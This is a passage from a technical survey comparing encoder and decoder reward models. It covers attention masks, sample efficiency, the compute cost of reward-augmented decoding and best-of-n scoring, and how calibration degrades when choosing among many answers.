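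Any experiment that switches a model from one-way to two-way attention measures the benefit of two-way attention minus any remaining harm from the switch. Rastogi's result therefore shows only that removing the mask with light fine-tuning is a bad idea, not that one-way attention is better for decisions. Similarly, the gains in StartLux-Decision may understate how much two-way attention helps a model that has had it from the beginning. Ettin's encoders had it from the beginning, but they also had a different training objective.

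Rastogi's setup is more relevant to a developer who has a chat decoder and a few tens of thousands of preference pairs. The safe choice for that developer is to keep the decoder's one-way attention mask.

### How much data each architecture needs

Sample efficiency is how much a model learns from a given amount of data. The best matched comparison of sample efficiency is between DeBERTaV3 (the base of PairRM) and ModernBERT (the base of TinyRM), two encoders common in work on small reward models. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) trained a French ModernBERT on the same texts as an existing French DeBERTaV3.

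DeBERTaV3 made one pass over 275 billion tokens. ModernBERT trained on 1 trillion tokens, repeating the same data more than three times, but had a lower average score on every task. DeBERTaV3 scored 84.8 on XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, and 83.0 on question answering, while ModernBERT scored 83.3 and 81.3. On paraphrase detection, the difference was within the variation between random seeds. DeBERTaV3 also improved faster during pretraining.

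DeBERTaV3 was far slower to train than ModernBERT. It took about 2,700 GPU-hours, while ModernBERT took about 1,300 even though it needed more text. Per token, DeBERTaV3 used more than seven times as many GPU-hours. Antoun and colleagues attribute much of this gap to software optimizations that the DeBERTa code lacked, so the gap could narrow.

DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT both have two-way attention, so the direction of attention can't explain their difference in sample efficiency. The training signal may explain part of it. DeBERTaV3's swapped-token task gives feedback on every token, as next-token prediction does, while ModernBERT gets feedback only on the 30% of tokens that are hidden. If so, learning quickly from little text depends on how many predictions the model makes on that text during training, and an encoder can make as many as a decoder. But DeBERTaV3 also represents word positions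 differently, and Antoun and colleagues didn't test the two features separately.

A second ModernBERT, trained on better, carefully filtered data, plateaued sooner but at about the same level. Antoun and colleagues suspect the French benchmarks have become too easy to show differences between good models.

Encoders can also be harder to fine-tune. Several ModernBERT runs failed to converge on French question answering, and the final model was particularly sensitive to the learning rate. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues likewise found that models with masked pretraining were more sensitive to the learning rate than models with causal pretraining. Training a small encoder once takes little compute, but a developer may have to train it many times, as Pan did with TinyRM, before finding settings that work.

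All these curves are plotted against pretraining tokens, but a developer building a reward model usually downloads a pretrained network and wants to know how many *preference pairs* it will need. The sources consulted contain no learning curves that vary the number of pairs for both an encoder and a decoder. The closest evidence is the fine-tuning in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, which stopped after at most 32,000 labeled examples, about the size of a small preference dataset. Masked pretraining was still better for classification with that little data, but the team didn't vary the amount, and all the models had two-way attention during fine-tuning.

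Existing reward models can't provide this comparison, because TinyRM and Skywork's decoders differ in much more than the number of preference pairs they were trained on. A proper experiment would take fairly little compute with Ettin, whose weights are public. Someone could train a matched Ettin encoder and decoder on the same sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 preference pairs and see whether their performance curves cross.

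### How far the results carry over to preference scoring

The results from typed decisions apply best to pairwise reward models. TinyRM's task is a typed decision with two options. A causal mask would restrict the first response much as it restricts the text in StartLux-Decision.

In StartLux-Decision, the question comes after the text, which is the worse order for a causal model. Putting the question first might therefore give a causal model some of the gain from two-way attention, and testing this would be a useful control. A pointwise reward model has less to gain from two-way attention because its prompt already comes before the response.

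Typed decisions and preferences also respond differently to other design choices. Rastogi found that the base, chat-tuned and reasoning versions of the same decoder did equally well, whereas chat tuning added 5 to 8 points in the reward models of Malik and colleagues. Rastogi also compared five readouts, from a simple similarity score with half a million parameters to a network with 27 million, and all were between 81.3% and 82.0% accurate on familiar data. But Pan reported significant differences between readouts for TinyRM. There is therefore no strong reason to assume that the mask affects typed decisions and preferences in the same way.

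Noisy labels would make any advantage harder to see. MNLI consists of short sentence pairs on which people mostly agree, while in older preference collections disagreement limits accuracy to 60% to 70%. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the test labels are wrong at random. A model that is right with probability $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

so every true difference between two models shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. With 30% of the labels wrong, Ettin's largest gap, 3.6 points, would show up as 1.4. That is easy to miss on a benchmark of a few thousand pairs.

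In Ettin, the 150M encoder scores between the 400M and 1B decoders on MNLI, so its advantage is roughly equivalent to having 2.7 to 6.7 times as many parameters. Weller and colleagues speculate that a 3B encoder would probably outperform the decoders of 7B or more that lead text-embedding rankings, which is consistent with this ratio. But the 8B Skywork model is 20 times the size of TinyRM, so even if the whole advantage carried over to preferences, it would offset only part of the difference in size.

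## Reward-augmented decoding and the cost of scoring

Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) uses a reward model to steer a response while the policy is writing it. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, chose a causal decoder as the reward model because scoring with two-way attention would have taken far more computation. The matched comparisons suggest that two-way attention may bring some accuracy, but whether it is practical depends on how often the reward model has to score and how much text it must process each time.

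### Scoring each possible next token

At every step, the policy computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary. RAD keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, appends each of them separately to the text so far, and has the reward model score the k resulting texts. The policy then samples its next token from the probabilities

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z + \beta\rho)$$

where $z$ holds the k logits, $\rho$ holds the k rewards (each between 0 and 1), and $\beta$ sets how strongly the rewards count. The policy's weights never change.

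Adding $\beta\rho$ to a logit multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$ before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. With $\beta$ = 10, the difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of the second token by about 2.7, so the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64.

The reward model must therefore score text that breaks off anywhere, although a standard reward model learns only from complete responses. Deng and Raffel trained theirs to predict the rating of the whole text from every prefix. For a text of $l$ tokens with rating $\hat r$, the loss is

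$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

where $r_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens. The denominator is the sum of the weights, so this is a weighted average in which longer prefixes count more. If a four-token text has a rating of 1 and the predictions are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the loss is 0.073. As with PPO's value model, a causal network can make all these predictions in one pass.

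### From km² to km

At step $t$, each of the k candidate texts is $t$ tokens long. If the reward model has to process every text from the start, the total over a response of $m$ tokens (leaving out the prompt) is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} k\,t = \frac{k\,m(m+1)}{2}$$

which grows with $km^2$. With prefix caching, a causal model reuses the stored keys and values of the text so far and computes only one new position per candidate, which makes k tokens per step and $km$ in total. Once the policy has picked a candidate, the code keeps that candidate's stored values and discards the others.

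With k = 20 candidate tokens per step and m = 500 generated tokens, the reward model processes about 2.5 million tokens without caching and 10,000 with it. An encoder can't use the cache, so it has to process all 2.5 million.

Processing 250 times as many tokens more than cancels the advantage of a small model. A network performs roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter for each token. Steering this response would take an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters about 2,000 trillion operations, while a decoder 20 times its size would need 160 trillion. The encoder needs fewer operations only for responses shorter than 39 tokens. With a 200-token prompt, which the encoder must reprocess for every candidate, the decoder's total is lower from the second token on.

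### What RAD costs and achieves

Deng and Raffel used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, as their reward model. For k = 20, they put the total cost of generation at 3.4 times the usual cost when the policy is GPT-2 Large, and at 1.03 times when it is LLaMA 65B. These are estimates from operation counts, not timings. They follow almost directly from the sizes of the two models:

$$\text{relative cost} \approx 1 + k\,\frac{N_{\text{reward model}}}{N_{\text{policy}}}$$

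The 3% overhead therefore depends on a very small reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter reward model would increase the compute needed for decoding by about 17%, and its 8-billion-parameter models would more than triple it.

Operation counts also leave out memory. GPT-2 Small stores 18,432 numbers per token, or about 37 kilobytes at the usual two bytes each. If the code keeps a separate copy for each of the 20 candidates, the copies for a 500-token text take up about 370 megabytes. Deng and Raffel note that tracking and copying these values slows generation.

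In the main test of RAD, GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts from a collection meant to provoke toxic text. The highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations averaged 0.384 without steering and 0.148 with RAD at k = 20 and $\beta$ = 100. Steering made the text slightly less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 11.3 to 13.7. A policy trained with PPO had a toxicity of 0.218 and a perplexity of 14.3, although these figures come from an earlier paper that used an earlier version of the toxicity scorer.

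RAD had a weaker effect on LLaMA 65B, whose toxicity fell only from 0.337 to 0.232 at the same settings. Deng and Raffel suspect that mismatched tokenizers are the cause. The reward model, GPT-2 Small, shares a tokenizer with GPT-2 Large but not with LLaMA, so it may receive a candidate token split in an unfamiliar way. They recommend using a small reward model from the same family as the policy, which in practice means a decoder.

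### An earlier test of one-way and two-way guidance

Causal scoring had experimental support before RAD. *Which Discriminator for Cooperative Text Generation?* (Chaffin, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of discriminator, which are classifiers that steer generation towards a desired class. All three started from BERT. The first kept BERT's two-way attention, and the second used a causal mask. The third, a generative discriminator, also used a causal mask, but it computed how probable the text was under each class and could score every possible next token at once.

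The team trained the models to tell positive from negative product reviews and to recognize four news topics, using texts cut to various lengths. Accuracy started at chance and rose quickly with text length before leveling off. The two-way model did best and the generative one worst, but the gaps were small and appeared only as accuracy neared its plateau. Two-way attention made no visible difference early in a text, when most steering decisions are still to come.

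Each discriminator then guided a search that tried 50 continuations for every token the language model generated. The two-way model's small lead in accuracy carried over to the generated text. Doubling the number of continuations closed the gap for the causal model, which still took less time than the two-way model because it could reuse earlier computation. The generative discriminator lost its expected speed advantage because it needs one pass per class and the search explored few alternatives at each position. On the reviews, it used 1,685 more passes on average than the other kind of discriminator, and its text matched the desired class about 10 points less often.

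Chaffin and colleagues concluded that causal discriminators are the better choice for guided generation. Their causal model did only slightly worse than the bidirectional one, despite the disadvantage of starting from BERT's weights, which were pretrained with bidirectional attention. Similarly, in the Ettin experiments, encoders turned into decoders kept most of their accuracy on MNLI. Both results come from classification, however, and preferences between long responses may depend more on context.

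### Sixteen finished responses

Best-of-n has different requirements because the responses are complete before scoring starts. The table gives the compute needed to score 16 responses of 500 tokens each to a 200-token prompt, again at two operations per parameter per token.

| Reward model | Input | Tokens processed | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B decoder | One response | 11,200 | 179 |
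| 8B decoder, prompt cached | One response | 8,200 | 131 |
| 0.4B encoder | One response | 11,200 | 9 |
| 0.4B decoder, prompt cached | One response | 8,200 | 7 |
| 0.4B encoder | All pairs, both orders | 288,000 | 230 |
| 0.4B encoder | 15 successive comparisons | 18,000 | 14 |

A pointwise encoder needs a twentieth of the operations of the 8B decoder because it is a twentieth of the size. Its bidirectional attention does not contribute to this saving. A causal model of the encoder's size would need slightly fewer operations, because it can process the prompt once and reuse the result for all 16 responses.

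Pairwise input can eliminate the compute saved by using a small encoder. Comparing all pairs of 16 responses in both orders takes 240 passes over 1,200 tokens each, which uses more compute than scoring every response with a model 20 times as large. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, so the small encoder uses less compute for up to 12 responses and more from 13 on. If each pair is run in only one order, the encoder uses more compute from 25 responses on. A causal model of the same size could reduce the tokens processed in the full comparison from 288,000 to 128,200 by storing its computation for the prompt and first response and reusing it for each response compared with the first.

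The 15 successive comparisons keep most of the encoder's advantage. For PairRanker, comparing responses successively worked nearly as well as comparing each pair, so a developer who only needs the winner has little reason to compare all the pairs. Comparing every response with one reference, as PairRM can do for reinforcement learning, also takes 15 passes.

Caching matters more when the prompt is long. With a 4,000-token conversation, it reduces the 8B decoder's computation from 1,152 to 192 trillion operations, but the pointwise encoder still needs only 58 trillion. Sharing a prompt among 16 responses can reduce computation by at most a factor of 16, which is less than the twentyfold difference in size between the two models.

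These figures exclude the compute needed to match queries with keys, which grows with the length of the text. By Deng and Raffel's approximation, including it would add about 10% for a 1,200-token pair in an encoder the size of ModernBERT-large with full attention in every layer, and less than 2% for a 700-token input in the 8B decoder. The pairwise figures are therefore slightly too favorable to the encoder.

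Pan argues for small reward models because scoring now requires ongoing compute. A large reward model used in RLHF takes up compute once, whereas one that filters data, routes requests between agents or guides generation runs repeatedly. An encoder like TinyRM suits data filtering well because the texts are complete. It is poorly suited to guided generation because it can't reuse cached computation as the text grows, and TinyRM also needs a second response for comparison.

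### Latency, throughput and memory

Operation counts don't translate directly into time. Latency is how long a user waits for one result, throughput is how much text the hardware processes per second when fully loaded, and memory limits how many texts it can process together. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ModernBERT, reports throughput and memory measured on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The last three columns are in thousands of tokens per second. Texts in the mixed set average 256 tokens, with a maximum of 476.

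| Encoder | Parameters | Largest batch, 512 tokens | 512 tokens | Mixed lengths | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 330M | 792 | 54.4 | 27.2 | – |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 434M | 134 | 24.6 | 12.3 | – |
| ModernBERT-large | 395M | 770 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 46.8 |
| ModernBERT-base | 149M | 1,604 | 148.1 | 147.3 | 123.7 |

ModernBERT, TinyRM's base model, is more than twice as fast as PairRM's base model on texts of equal length and more than four times as fast on texts of mixed lengths. The older encoders lose half their speed on the mixed set because they also process the padding. ModernBERT avoids padding by joining the texts into one long sequence and restricting attention so that each text stays separate. This matters for best-of-n, where some responses may be several times as long as others.

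ModernBERT also keeps its speed on long inputs because only every third layer uses full attention. The rest use local attention, in which a token can attend only to others inside a 128-token window. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) reports that the base version processed 76,200 tokens per second on 512-token inputs and 71,100 on 8,192-token inputs, a drop of 7%. The original BERT was faster at 512 tokens, its maximum input length, processing 98,100 per second.

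When a model with local attention compares two 500-token responses placed one after the other, most tokens in one response are too far from those in the other to attend to them directly, except in the full-attention layers. Warner and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from local attention in their preliminary tests, but they didn't test comparisons between long texts.

At these speeds, ModernBERT-large would score the 16 responses in about 0.2 seconds with pointwise input. Comparing all pairs in both orders would take 5.5 to 6 seconds. The 15 successive comparisons would take only about 0.35 seconds at full load, but each depends on the previous winner, so the card processes one pair at a time and can't reach full load. A knockout tournament also needs 15 comparisons but takes less time because it runs them in four rounds of eight, four, two and one.

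Neither set of measurements includes a decoder, but a decoder and an encoder with the same layers should run at similar speeds on complete texts. Decoders can also use padding removal and local attention, and ModernBERT's alternation of local and full attention comes from recent decoders. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of ModernBERT-large take up 0.8 gigabytes, and those of an 8B decoder take up 16 gigabytes.

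### Scoring steps instead of tokens

Process reward models score steps, which are longer than single tokens but shorter than finished responses. Suppose the policy writes 500 tokens in ten steps and proposes four versions of each, after a 200-token prompt. An encoder has to process the prompt and all earlier steps again for every version, for a total of 19,000 tokens, while a decoder with caching processes 2,200. The 0.4B encoder then needs 15 trillion operations and the 8B decoder 35 trillion. Scoring by steps makes a small encoder practical again, though a causal model of the same size would need only about a ninth as much compute.

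Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, score steps with a process reward model. They point out that reward models trained on complete responses fit this use badly, since they have to judge partial ones. For mathematics, their training target for step $t$ of $n$ combines the quality of the step with the outcome of several sampled continuations:

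$$V_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(r_t^{(i)} + \gamma^{\,n-t} z^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the step's own rating, $z$ is 1 if a continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later outcomes less weight. If a step has a rating of 1, two more steps follow, three of four continuations succeed and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.75 × 0.9² ≈ 1.61.

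Preferences that a program cannot check must be labeled in other ways. Where continuations are easy to sample, a language-model judge evaluates them, and a step is labeled good if the judge approves more than half. In tutoring dialogues, where each continuation would need a student's replies, the judge rates the unfinished conversation directly. For general questions without clear steps, Shen and colleagues use a Bradley-Terry model trained on complete responses, which reintroduces the mismatch they set out to avoid. They found that choosing steps with the reward model helped most where answers were checkable, while further training of the policy helped more with subjective preferences.

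They also keep the policy's stored keys and values between steps. If the code instead joins the chosen step to the earlier text and reprocesses everything, the tokenizer may split the text differently at the join, which changes the policy's next predictions. An encoder reward model reprocesses the whole text at each step, so its scores could shift for the same reason.

Reusing the policy's computation for scoring also saves work. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer with about 46 million parameters that takes the policy's final vectors and averaged attention maps as input instead of the text. It combines the token vectors into a few weighted averages, passes information among them, and outputs a single score. The policy is causal, but the averages cover the whole response at once, so the scorer has no causal mask.

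The scorer ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 78.6% of the time for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and 85.3% of the time for a 4-billion-parameter one. Adding its scores to the reward in reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 2.9 points on average. Han and colleagues call it a process reward model, but it scores whole solutions and learns from the correctness of final answers. The scorer takes little compute, but it needs the attention map, which efficient attention code normally avoids storing and which has nearly 17 million cells per head and layer for a 4,096-token response. It also works only with the policy it was built for, and the team had to keep updating it as that policy changed.

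### Diffusion language models

Prefix caching relies on new text always being added at the end, but diffusion language models fill in tokens in any order. They start with a fixed-length response in which every token is masked, then fill in the positions they predict with the most confidence. Their attention is bidirectional, so they resemble a masked language model trained to generate whole responses.

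A reward model can use the gradient of its score to guide a diffusion language model. At each step, the method provisionally fills in the remaining blanks and scores the result with the reward model. A backward pass then estimates how the score would change with different tokens, and the method adds this estimate to the diffusion model's logits. A causal reward model can reuse almost none of its computation from earlier steps, because a new token in the middle changes the vectors of all the tokens after it, and the provisional text also changes between steps.

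In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found that the reward model's guidance stays useful for several tokens, whereas the diffusion model's own predictions have to be updated after each one. FastGuide therefore computes the guidance once for a group of up to eight positions and fills them one by one, postponing any token whose probability is too low after the update. The table shows results for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, on JudgeBench prompts. The reward model is Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter causal model. Each method generated four 128-token responses per prompt, and the table reports the reward of the best one.

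| Method | Seconds per response | Reward | Outside judge (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.8 | 1.52 | 3.97 |
| New guidance for every token | 37.3 | 2.53 | 4.05 |
| FastGuide | 9.6 | 2.08 | 4.02 |

Guiding every token added about 26 seconds per response, or 0.2 seconds per token, even with a fairly small reward model. FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times faster than guiding every token across two diffusion models and three sets of prompts, but it less clearly improved the responses. It always earned a higher reward than best-of-four without guidance, but the outside judge scored it higher in only two of the six comparisons, and the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.05 points.

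All the reward models in these main tests were causal. With a diffusion policy, an encoder would need about as much computation as a causal model of the same size, so the strongest practical argument for a causal reward model no longer applies. Because encoders are trained on masked text, they might also be able to score a partly masked response without the provisional filling, but this would need testing.

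FastGuide also shows that a network with two-way attention can reuse stored results if small errors are acceptable. After filling in a token, it recomputes the diffusion model's vectors only within two positions of that token and of the next one to fill, and uses slightly outdated keys and values everywhere else. Thaker and colleagues found that the resulting probabilities stayed close to those from a full update. An encoder reward model could take the same shortcut on text generated from left to right, but its scores might not be accurate enough for RAD, which often has to choose between candidates that differ by a single token.

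## StartLux-Decision: calibration before and after choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but other uses depend on the numbers themselves. A data filter might keep only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, and the reward model of Wu and colleagues writes a critique only when its quick judgment is uncertain. Both depend on calibration, which means that about 90% of the answers given a 90% chance of being right should be right. The developers of StartLux-Decision, the family of typed-decision models from the mask comparison, measured calibration in both its two-way attention models and its causal models. They found that a model can be well calibrated on single answers but overconfident about the best of many.

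### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $b$. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 51 are right (85%), and 60% confidence to 40 answers, of which 28 are right (70%). Overconfidence and underconfidence both add to the error, which is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

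A useless model can have a calibration error of zero. If it gives every response a 50% chance of beating the other, it is right exactly as often as it claims. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a study of how language models judge facts, therefore reports the Brier score as well. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with true frequency $\pi$, its expected value is

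$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-o)^2\big] = (p-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$$

The first term penalizes poor calibration and is zero only when $p = \pi$. The second is small when the model separates likely events from unlikely ones. The model that always predicts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that predicts 90% and is right 80% of the time has a better score, 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, despite a calibration error of 10 points.

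### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling often corrects overconfidence with little computation. A developer divides all the model's logits or scores by one number $T$, chosen on labeled examples that weren't used for training. For example, the Bradley-Terry formula converts a score gap of 2 into a preference of σ(2) = 88%. Dividing the scores by $T = 2$ reduces the gap to 1 and the preference to σ(1) = 73%. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so accuracy and best-of-n selection stay the same.

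Zhuang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each type of question in StartLux-Decision. All the temperatures were above 1, so the models were consistently overconfident before scaling. Temperature scaling also helped the four ModernBERT-type encoders that *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) trained to make typed decisions, reducing their calibration errors from 8–9 points to 4–5 points. A comparison of two architectures without temperature scaling may therefore show a difference in calibration that fitting a single temperature would remove.

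### A preference is not a chance of being right

Under a Bradley-Terry model, the first of two answers has an 88% chance of being preferred whether their scores are 3 and 1 or −4 and −6. Both answers can therefore be wrong even when the preference is perfectly calibrated.

*SWE-RM* (2025), which introduces a reward model for software-engineering agents, uses a definition that concerns one response at a time:

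$$\Pr(\text{response is correct} \mid r = \alpha) = \alpha \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Calibration matters when the score itself is the reward. If responses that score 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, reinforcement learning rewards them too much. Preference pairs alone can't teach a model this kind of calibration, so the developer also needs responses labeled as right or wrong.

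*RewardUQ* (2026) measures the calibration of preferences by counting every pair in both orders. Benchmarks label one response in each pair as chosen, and using only the probability the model gives to that response can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model always gives one response in each pair an 80% chance of being better and is right about 80 of 100 pairs, which is perfect calibration. It gives the chosen response 80% in 80 pairs and 20% in the other 20. Because the chosen response wins by definition, the observed frequency is 100% in both bins, and the calculated error is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 points. When every pair is counted in both orders, the 80% bin contains 80 wins and 20 losses, and the error is zero.

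"Calibration" has other meanings in this field. *CHARM* (2025) uses the word for matching a reward model's win rates to those implied by Chatbot Arena ratings, and *InfAlign* (2024) uses it for matching a response's score to its rank among other responses to the same prompt. Neither kind of calibration measures how often a model's stated preference is correct.

### Results for preference-trained reward models

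*RewardUQ* compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. With Qwen3 decoders of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all the methods had calibration errors below 10 points on RewardBench. The smaller models mostly gave preferences near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their preferences were further from 50%. These figures are fairly favorable because the team had discarded settings whose calibration error exceeded 5 points on validation data.

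Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in mathematics because a small mistake can ruin the whole answer. In their appendix, they compute each response's probability of being best by dividing its score by the sum of the four scores. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so the code presumably takes exponentials first.

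They also prove that calibrated pairs don't guarantee calibrated rankings. Suppose responses A, B and C are equally good, so all six orders are equally likely. A model gives a probability of 1/3 to ABC, 1/3 to CBA and 1/12 to each of the other four orders. It correctly gives each response a 50% chance of beating any other. But it gives A a 42% chance of being best and B only 17%, when the true figure for both is 33%. A model with one score per response can't make this mistake, because equal preferences would mean equal scores. Thies and colleagues show that such models can still fail in similar ways across several prompts.

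The training objective seems to affect calibration a good deal. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models to predict ordered levels of quality, then fits a scale and an offset to turn score gaps into confidence. It reports a calibration error of 2.8 points on the normal part of RM-Bench. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which has a calibration error of 26.7 points on RewardBench when sorting answers into bad, normal and good. Training it to output a probability for each quality level lowered the error to 10.6, and a further version reached 5.2. Accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 90.9%, so part of the improvement came from getting more answers right.

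### Encoders and decoders compared

Direct comparisons of encoders and decoders are rare, and their results conflict. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested how well masked and causal language models pick out true statements. In each of five pairs with similar accuracy, the causal model was clearly better calibrated. With the best two ways of computing confidence, every causal model had a Brier score of 0.2 or lower, and no masked model did. The paper's main explanation is that masked models don't learn to assign a probability to a whole sentence. That explanation would not apply to TinyRM or PairRM, because their training directly optimizes their output probabilities.

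In contrast, *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) found that BERT models with six or more layers had smaller calibration errors, about 3 points, than Gemma and Llama decoders. But a BERT with four layers had an error of 16.5 points, so depth alone made a large difference. The study did not match the models on size or training, and it did not try temperature scaling.

In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), fine-tuned encoders had errors of 4.6 to 5.8 points on familiar data, roughly between those of two Qwen3.5 decoders. The 4-billion-parameter decoder had errors of 4.0 to 4.6 points, and the 2-billion-parameter decoder had errors of 5.6 to 6.0. On unfamiliar data, the encoders' errors rose to between 5.7 and 6.5 points.

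None of the three studies involves preferences between responses. Reward models built on the matched Ettin models of Weller and colleagues would be a better test.

### Two variants of StartLux-Decision

StartLux-Decision comes in two variants. *Instant* answers in a single pass and uses two-way attention in its full-attention layers. *AutoThink* is causal and also begins with a single pass, which gives a probability $p_0$ for every option. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, AutoThink returns $p_0$ as its answer. Otherwise it writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, computes new probabilities $p_1$ and returns a weighted average:

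$$p = 0.25\,p_0 + 0.75\,p_1$$

In one example, a user asks to export eight records. The rules send any case under legal hold to a human reviewer, except for very small exports. In a single pass, the 27B model gave "escalate" 57% and "approve" 41%. After reasoning, it applied the exception and gave "approve" 99.5%, so the final probability of "approve" was 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.75 × 0.995 = 0.85.

Across DecisionPivot's 7,800 questions, the 27B model answered 39% directly and got 96% of those right. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 errors and introducing 94.

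AutoThink learned when to stop reasoning partly through reinforcement learning. For a reasoning text of length $|\tau|$, the reward was

$$r = S(p_1) - S(p_0) - 0.0001 \times \max(0,\; |\tau| - 3072)$$

where $S$ is a score that, like the Brier score, is best on average when the stated probabilities are true. Reasoning earns a reward if it improves the probabilities, and a text that runs to the 4,096-token limit loses about 0.1. At 9B, the share of reasoning texts that ended by themselves rose from 46% to 94%, and their average length fell by 65%. The effect on calibration was small. At 4B, the error after reasoning fell from 9.0 to 8.1 points, but with temperature scaling it was 3.1 before this training and 3.2 after it.

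### Why the results don't isolate attention

The table shows calibration errors in percentage points. The last column comes from 2,986 held-out examples similar to the training data.

| Size | Instant, DecisionPivot | AutoThink, DecisionPivot | AutoThink, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 7.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 9B | 6.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 27B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The causal variant is much better calibrated at 4B and 9B, and the two variants are level at 27B. The better calibration cannot be attributed to the causal mask, because AutoThink also reasons and averages two sets of probabilities, and the training differences that complicated the accuracy comparison apply here too.

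Some of these differences can change calibration by as much as the gaps in the table. At 27B, increasing the weight of $p_1$ from 50% to 75% cut the calibration error on held-out data from 3.7 to 1.6 points but raised it on the Decision Index. In a separate experiment with a 4B single-pass model, Zhuang and colleagues changed only the training objective, which cut the calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 points and barely changed the benchmark score (52.5 against 52.6).

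Reasoning also makes more answers correct, which reduces overconfidence even if the stated probabilities stay the same. This can go far enough to make a model underconfident, though only the 27B AutoThink model is underconfident on average, perhaps because a quarter of its final probability still comes from the judgment it made before reasoning.

Calibration also depends on the test set. AutoThink's error grows with model size on DecisionPivot but shrinks with size on the held-out data, so a calibration figure from one test set is weak evidence of how a model will behave on other data.

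A fair test would compare the causal and two-way models from the mask experiment before either learns to reason, using a separate temperature for each. Most of the two-way models have higher benchmark scores, but better answers don't guarantee better probabilities.

### Choosing the best of 32

Zhuang and colleagues also used the 9B model as a verifier, which estimates the probability that a proposed answer is correct. When it scored answers individually, 92% of those it gave 80% to 90% were correct, so its estimates were slightly too low. The team then used the same verifier, with unchanged weights, to choose the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each question. Of the chosen answers with scores of 80% to 90%, only 78% were correct.

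A constructed example shows how this can happen. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the verifier gives every answer either 80% or some low score.

- On easy questions, four in five answers get 80%, and 95% of these are right.
- On hard questions, one in five answers gets 80%, and 20% of these are right.

For single answers, the verifier's 80% is perfectly calibrated, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. Now let it choose the best of several answers, breaking ties at random:

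| Answers per question | Winners with a stated 80% that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 32 | 58% |

With one answer per question, hard questions supply only a fifth of the 80% scores. When the verifier chooses the best of 32, they supply half of the chosen answers, because nearly every hard question has at least one answer that scores 80% by luck. The verifier was right on average before selection only because its overconfidence on hard questions and its underconfidence on easy ones canceled out. Selection raises the share of hard questions, so the two errors no longer cancel. A single temperature can't correct this, because it would change every 80% to the same new number whether there were two candidates or 32.

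Statisticians call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits the term to Smith and Winkler, who showed in 2006 that estimates for the alternatives people select are too high on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect. In its simplest form, the best-looking of $n$ candidates overstates its true quality by

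$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_n$$

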